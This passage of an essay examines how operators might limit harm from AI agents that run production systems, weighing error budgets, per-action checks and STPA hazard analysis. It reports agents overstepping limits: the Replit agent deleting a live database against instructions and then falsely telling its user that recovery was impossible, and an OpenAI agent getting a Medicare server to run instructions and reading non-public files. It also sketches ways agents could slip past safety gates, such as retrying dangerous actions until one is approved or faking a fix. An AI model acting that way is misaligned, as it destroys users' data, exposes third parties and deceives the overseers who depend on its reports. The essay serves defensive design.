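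In *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026) apply this model to automatic repair. Their agent can make a repair, wait for more evidence, call a person or deliberately do nothing. The cost is the rate of false repairs, meaning repairs that fail or make the incident worse. They trained the agent on past decisions because experimenting on a live service could cause outages.

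On a test application with 41 services, a fixed list of repairs resolved 76.1% of incidents, with a false-repair rate of 18.3%. The trained agent resolved 78.6%, but this includes incidents resolved by people, to whom it passed 36.5% of decisions. Its false-repair rate was 11.2%, slightly above the 10% limit that Dai and colleagues had set. They state that their method gives no formal guarantee, partly because nobody can verify that past records cover every situation the agent will meet.

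Their cost also counts every false repair equally. They point out that restarting a database and clearing a cache may each have a 70% chance of success, but the restart can affect far more of the system and is much harder to undo. They therefore added a check that rejects any action that could affect too much of the system, would be too hard to undo or has too uncertain an outcome. Without that check, the false-repair rate rose to 20.1%, higher than with the fixed list. This is good evidence for checking each action separately, even when training already accounts for the average.

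Counting user-minutes would fix the equal weighting, but a limit on the expected total would still allow rare disasters. Suppose the limit is 10% of the example service's budget, or 432,000 user-minutes a month. Six of the risky restarts a month would stay within it, with an expected total of 418,800 user-minutes. But each month there would be an 11% chance that at least one of them causes a cascade that uses up 3 million user-minutes.

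Some variants limit the worst outcomes instead of the average. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) estimates the tail risk of each step and compares it with the remaining budget. If the risk is below the budget, the agent takes the step and continues. If the risk equals the budget, it takes the step and then stops. If the risk is higher, the system rejects the step, restores the previous state and has the agent choose a different action.

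Letting an agent propose another action after a refusal is useful when a safer action exists, but repeated attempts can also get a dangerous action approved. Suppose errors in the estimate cause the gate to approve one in 100 dangerous actions. If the errors are independent, an agent that proposes 50 different dangerous actions has about a 39% chance of getting at least one approved. The gate should therefore count refusals and pass the task to a person after the first few.

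## Harm that uses no error budget

An agent can stay within every limit in the procedure above and still do serious harm, because those limits cover only interrupted service. Incidents from 2025 and 2026 show how much other harm they leave out.

### An outage at Amazon

In December 2025, some customers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lost access to Cost Explorer, a tool that shows their spending. The Financial Times later linked the outage to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the newspaper relied on four unnamed people, one of whom said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention. The radio station WIXX repeats the newspaper's claims that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours.

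Amazon rejects this account. It calls the interruption brief, without giving a duration. It blames misconfigured access permissions and says the same problem could have happened with any tool or by hand. It also says the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer contacted it about the problem. The Decoder adds that the region was one of two in mainland China, and that Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

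User-minutes suit this incident fairly well, since the main harm was that people couldn't use a tool until it came back. Any total is an estimate, though. If 1,000 people would have been using Cost Explorer in that region at any moment, a 13-hour outage adds up to 780,000 lost user-minutes. If "brief" means one hour, the total is 60,000.

How much of the error budget an outage uses depends on which users the operator counts. If the operator counts only users in the affected region, the 13-hour outage is 780 bad minutes, or 18 times the monthly budget at 99.9%. If it counts Cost Explorer users worldwide and all 39 regions are equally busy, the same outage is 20 bad minutes, or 46% of the monthly budget. A limit set as a percentage of the worldwide budget therefore lets an agent do 39 times as much damage to a single region as the same percentage of that region's own budget.

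The count is the same whichever account of the cause is right, and both accounts are reasons to check the action before it runs. Deleting an environment cuts off everyone who uses it until it is rebuilt, and a gate could calculate in advance how many users that would affect and for how long. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

### A deleted database at Replit

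In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building a web app with an AI agent from the software platform Replit. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). The agent still deleted the app's live database, which held executives' contact details.

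It then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data because it had destroyed every version of the database. This was false. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the restore worked. Fortune (2025) credits Lemkin with the restore, while the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes an article that credits Replit.

Suppose, as a guess, that ten people relied on the app and went without it for a day. That would be 14,400 user-minutes, only a third of the example service's one-percent limit.

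Suppose the agent had been right that the data was gone. Lemkin could have started again with an empty database within five minutes, which would have counted as 50 user-minutes. By this measure, the successful recovery was almost 300 times more harmful than the permanent loss would have been.

The example service has the same problem. Restoring its main database after a deletion loses 48.5 million user-minutes, as calculated earlier. Starting with an empty database after 15 minutes loses only 1.5 million user-minutes, but users lose everything they had stored. An agent that chose repairs by user-minutes alone would choose the empty database.

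The count also leaves out the age of the backup. If the backup is a day old, restoring it erases a day's work for 100,000 people, but the outage may be no longer than if the backup had been made a minute before the deletion.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible", and the company didn't give its agent an error budget for deletions. It began separating development databases from live ones, improved its restore function, and worked on a mode in which the agent can plan but can't change live code.

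A few days after learning of the Replit case, software engineer Vanlightly came across a report that Google's coding agent Gemini CLI had deleted the files of Anurag Gupta, who was trying it out. Files like these may not be part of any online service, in which case deleting them loses no user-minutes.

### Files on a Medicare website

Early on 19 June 2026, an agent running internally at OpenAI opened non-public files on a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Researchers use the site for statistics. The agent's task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*.

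Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes the email in which OpenAI described the incident to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records or personal information, or deleted anything.

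Some security researchers doubt that this was hacking. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reports that the site's archived code directed visitors to an address that required no login, so the agent may have gone where the site sent it. According to OpenAI's email, the agent also ran instructions and wrote a file, which goes beyond opening a public page, but the open address could explain how it got that far. Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs when Martin wrote.

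Reading files doesn't normally interrupt anyone, so the best estimate of the lost user-minutes is zero. Services Australia's staff saw OpenAI's email on 11 September, 84 days after the breach. The forecasting formula that Brown's team uses multiplies the time to detect by the number of affected users. With zero affected users, the result is zero even when the time to detect is 84 days, or about 121,000 minutes.

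The harm was the agent's access to the Medicare web portal. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles calling the impact "relatively minor". That is reasonable if the agent saw only aggregate statistics and internal file names, but the government still had to set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation.

The extent of the access also took time to emerge. Marles said at first that contacts with three other government websites looked entirely normal. OpenAI later said, according to TechRadar, that its agents had found an exposed access key for a Victorian health reporting system and retrieved configuration details and survey statistics. Another agent had used specially written queries to infer hidden details of a wildfire database.

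The cyberattack on MediSecure, an electronic prescription service, shows what a more serious leak might involve. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists the attack, which exposed information about 12.9 million people and eventually forced the company into administration. Investigators could count the people affected, but no duration makes sense for such a leak, because an attacker may need only minutes to copy the records and the people in them can't make the information secret again.

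A rule that requires companies to report outages by user-minutes, such as the FCC's, would not have applied to the Medicare breach. In November 2026 the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of AI-related cyber risks. Officials are to consider deadlines for reporting incidents like the breach, though EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review creates no duty to report.

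### Losses that appear late or not at all

An online service can lose data while it appears to work normally. In February 2026 OpenAI found that entries were missing from its customers' audit logs, which record events such as someone creating or deleting an access key. It could recover only some of them, because neither its cloud provider nor its own systems had kept a full history of changes. OpenAI's account of the incident doesn't attribute the loss to an agent. A customer might discover the harm months later, when they investigate a stolen key and find no record of who created it.

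An agent could cause similar delayed harm by deleting old backups to free disk space. Nobody loses service that day, so the gate would deduct nothing and release the whole reservation. If the main database fails the next month, engineers have no backup to restore. The harm may then count against whoever was working on the database when it failed, instead of the agent that deleted the backups.

A wrong answer can use no error budget, because a server can return it and record the request as a success. For example, a map can load normally but show the wrong name for a city. Google has studied such a failure in Google Maps, judging by the title of an analysis listed on its website, *The Case of the Misnamed Cities*.

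Suppose a fault on the example service affects 10% of users for ten minutes. The log records 100,000 lost user-minutes if they see an error message, but none if they see a plausible but wrong bank balance, although some of them may then spend money they don't have. An agent could appear to fix an outage by making the server return an empty page and report success.

User-minutes also leave out people who don't use the service. Patients have a stake in what a Medicare website discloses, but the site's regular users are researchers. The list of protected users suggested earlier for emergency calls and hospitals would not help these patients, because it covers the operator's own accounts. User-minutes similarly miss the harm an agent does to another organisation's systems. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, but OpenAI's own services could have met every objective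 that month.

### Why a monthly refill misprices permanent harm

An error budget sets a tolerable rate of failure. Refilling it makes sense because service comes back after an outage. Someone who lost ten minutes in March can have a fully working service in April, even though those minutes are gone forever. A service that runs at 99.9% availability for ten years can end in as good a state as it began.

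Stored data doesn't recover like this. Suppose the example service keeps a mailbox for each of its 100,000 users, and its operator applies the same objective to them, permitting a permanent loss of 0.1% of mailboxes a month. The first month's losses are 100 mailboxes. After ten years of using the full budget:

share of original mailboxes left = 0.999^120 = 88.7%

More than 11,000 people have lost everything in their mailboxes, although the operator met its objective in all 120 months.

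A permanent loss can also use more or less of the budget depending on the date. Suppose the operator counts a user as without service from when an agent deletes their account until the end of the calendar month. Deleting an account at the start of a 30-day month uses 43,200 user-minutes, the entire one-percent limit. Deleting it 24 hours before the month ends uses 1,440, so the agent could delete 30 accounts within the same limit. The next day the budget is full again, and the deleted accounts no longer appear in the list of users.

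A longer horizon would be fairer. Someone who would have used the account continuously for another ten years loses about 5.26 million user-minutes, more than the whole service's monthly budget. Under that count, the gate would never let an agent delete even one account, so the operator could simply forbid it. But counting ten years of lost use would be absurd for a small preview image that software can regenerate in a second. The operator has to know what the data is and whether another copy exists.

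Recovery also has a time limit. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, customers on its Core plan can restore a live database to any point in the past seven days. If an agent deletes rows and nobody notices for eight days, this restore can no longer bring them back, even if the month's error budget is untouched.

Disclosures differ in the same way. An engineer can replace a leaked access key within minutes, and a government can issue a new driving licence, but a patient can't get a new medical history. A limit that refills may be tolerable for leaked keys if engineers always replace them quickly, but it would be unacceptable for medical records.

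### Indicators for correctness, freshness and durability

Defenders of error budgets can reply that availability is only one possible indicator. An operator can define others as ratios of good to total, and give each its own objective:

correctness = answers that match a trusted reference ÷ answers checked

freshness = answers based on data newer than a set age ÷ all answers

durability = records still readable and intact ÷ records that should exist

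Freshness is the easiest to measure if the data includes a date. Measuring it would reveal when an agent had stopped a nightly update and left users reading yesterday's figures.

Checking correctness takes more work. If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, an operator has to check about 3,000 randomly chosen answers for a 95% chance of finding a mistake. This is practical for bank balances, which a program can recompute, but many questions have no stored answer to compare against. The reference answer must also come from a separate source, or the check may repeat the original error.

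Durability is measured against the number of records that should exist. If the operator takes that number from the database the agent can edit, the agent can delete half the records with valid commands and durability will stay at 100%. The operator needs a separate inventory that the agent can't edit. The target also has to be far stricter than the one for availability, since 99.9% durability allows the loss of a million records in a billion.

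An operator could use these measures to detect some silent failures early enough to reverse them. After a permanent loss, the measures can show only how much is missing. They also don't help much with unauthorised disclosure. An operator could compare the number of authorised reads with the total, but a server that wrongly accepts a request may also log it as authorised.

Practising restores would be more useful than another ratio, because it would show an operator how long recovery takes and how old the recovered data is. The operator would then not have to rely on an agent's statement that recovery is impossible.

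### A zero allowance for irreversible actions

Google reliability leaders Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) write in *The Evolution of SRE at Google* that error budgets worked well for web services that stored little data, but that today's products can have losses that must never occur. They describe privacy breaches, data loss and failures to comply with regulations as having "error budgets of zero".

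Treynor Sloss had also argued earlier that 100% reliability is the wrong target for almost everything. The two positions are compatible, because the earlier argument was that users can't tell 99.999% availability from 100% when their own wifi and power fail more often. Those failures can hide a brief interruption, but they don't make up for lost or leaked records. A budget of zero doesn't eliminate the risk, so a company still has to decide how much to spend on reducing it.

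The simplest way to limit irreversible harm by an agent is to ban actions that nobody can undo. Applied literally, the ban would stop a lot of routine work, such as sending an email or removing expired logs. It would also miss accidents, since even an ordinary restart has a tiny chance of destroying data. The operator could ban actions that are meant to be irreversible and separately limit the chance that other actions have irreversible effects.

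An operator can make many deletions reversible by delaying them. The agent marks a file as deleted, users stop seeing it, and a separate program erases it 30 days later unless someone objects. This would let an agent clean up storage without the power to destroy anything immediately. The delay takes extra storage and gives an attacker more time to steal the data. It can also conflict with a user's request for prompt erasure.

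A ban on irreversible changes would not have prevented the Medicare access, because reading a file does not change it. A dry run that lists only changes would not have shown the harm either. To prevent disclosure, the operator has to limit what an agent can read and where it can send what it has read.

### Separate limits beside the budget

An operator could therefore keep the user-minute allowance for interruptions and set other limits beside it:

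| Harm | What to count | Possible limit | Refills each month? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupted service | User-minutes | The agent's allowance | Yes |
| Wrong answers | People who received one | A small number | Only after someone corrects the answers |
| Permanent loss | Records without a tested backup | Zero | No |
| Disclosure | People whose data the agent can read | Those the task requires | No |
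| Damage to outside systems | Systems the agent can reach | A fixed list | No |

The gate would approve an action only if it met every limit. This avoids having to decide how many user-minutes a medical record is worth, but sometimes an operator must trade one harm against another. Suppose a security update fixes a flaw that lets anyone read the example service's messages, but installing it would use 50,000 user-minutes. The one-percent limit would block the update and leave the messages exposed. The gate could refer such conflicts to a person.

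These limits also have to apply to every system the agent contacts. Services Australia could have secured its website better, but it had no way to set an allowance for an agent it didn't know about. OpenAI controlled the agent and could have restricted which addresses it contacted and what kinds of request it sent. However, a research agent with a short list of permitted websites will fail to answer some legitimate questions.

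### Google's case for hazard analysis

Choosing these limits requires knowing which harms are possible, including ones that have never happened. Falzone and Treynor Sloss argue that Google's usual method, learning from past failures, is poorly suited to identifying them because the company's engineers work hard to prevent the failures they would learn from. They recommend adding *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), which builds on the work of Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT.

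STPA treats an accident as a failure to control a system. A controller needs a goal, a way to act, a model of the system and feedback about its current state. An accident can happen even when every part works as its designers intended, if the parts interact badly. Engineers look at each action a controller can take and ask when it would be unsafe. STPA recognises four possibilities, applied here to an agent that can delete data:

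| How an action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't take it when needed | The agent leaves a user's records in place after a request for erasure |
| The controller takes a wrong or inadequate action | The agent deletes the live database instead of a test copy |
| The controller takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The agent deletes the old copy before the new one is complete |
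| The controller stops too soon or continues too long | The agent clears out old files and goes on to delete current ones |

The aim is to keep the system out of a *hazard state*, a condition that leads to a loss if circumstances turn bad. At Replit, the hazard state began when an agent doing development work became able to change a live database. Users may have lost no service while the agent had that ability. Separating the development database from the live one removes the hazard state, whatever the agent does.

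Falzone and Treynor Sloss illustrate the method with an outage at Google in 2021. Google gives internal services quotas of computing resources, and a program called the *rightsizer* reduces the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its share. The obvious unsafe action is to cut a quota below what the service needs. To find out how this could happen, engineers examine four places where control can fail:

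- the rightsizer's own calculation
- the information it receives
- the delivery of its command
- the quota system that carries the command out

Google's engineers had paid close attention to the quota calculation but understood less about the usage figures that went into it. In 2021 the rightsizer received an incorrect figure for a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service was using. Google delayed the reduction for several weeks so that someone could step in, but nobody received notice that it was pending. When the reduction took effect, it caused a significant outage.

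No alert based on failed requests would have fired during those weeks, because the pending cut had not yet affected anyone. The case also shows that delayed deletion protects data only if somebody learns what is about to be deleted.

A gate that limits an agent has the same weakness as the rightsizer. If a faulty log shows ten users for a database that has 100,000, the gate will approve a dangerous change while following its rules exactly. Engineers can look for such faults by applying STPA to the gate itself. In Google's case, the improvements involved redesigning other parts of the system that had seemed unrelated, rather than adding a new objective or error budget for the rightsizer.

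Google says that each analysis takes only weeks of engineering work, and that the company has found and dealt with hundreds of scenarios this way before they caused an outage. These results are encouraging, but Falzone and Treynor Sloss don't compare STPA with other methods or estimate how many of those scenarios would have led to real failures. Their detailed example is also an outage, which user-minutes can measure once it begins, so it is weaker evidence of how well STPA handles data loss and privacy breaches, for which they say error budgets are inadequate.

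Agents also make the analysis harder. Google's example involved one unsafe action, reducing a quota, while an agent that can write its own commands has more possible actions than anyone could list. Engineers can still analyse each permission and tool they give the agent, which is more practical when there are fewer tools. But they have to repeat the analysis when the agent gets a new tool, and they may overlook unintended routes, such as a public statistics page that accepts instructions for the server behind it.
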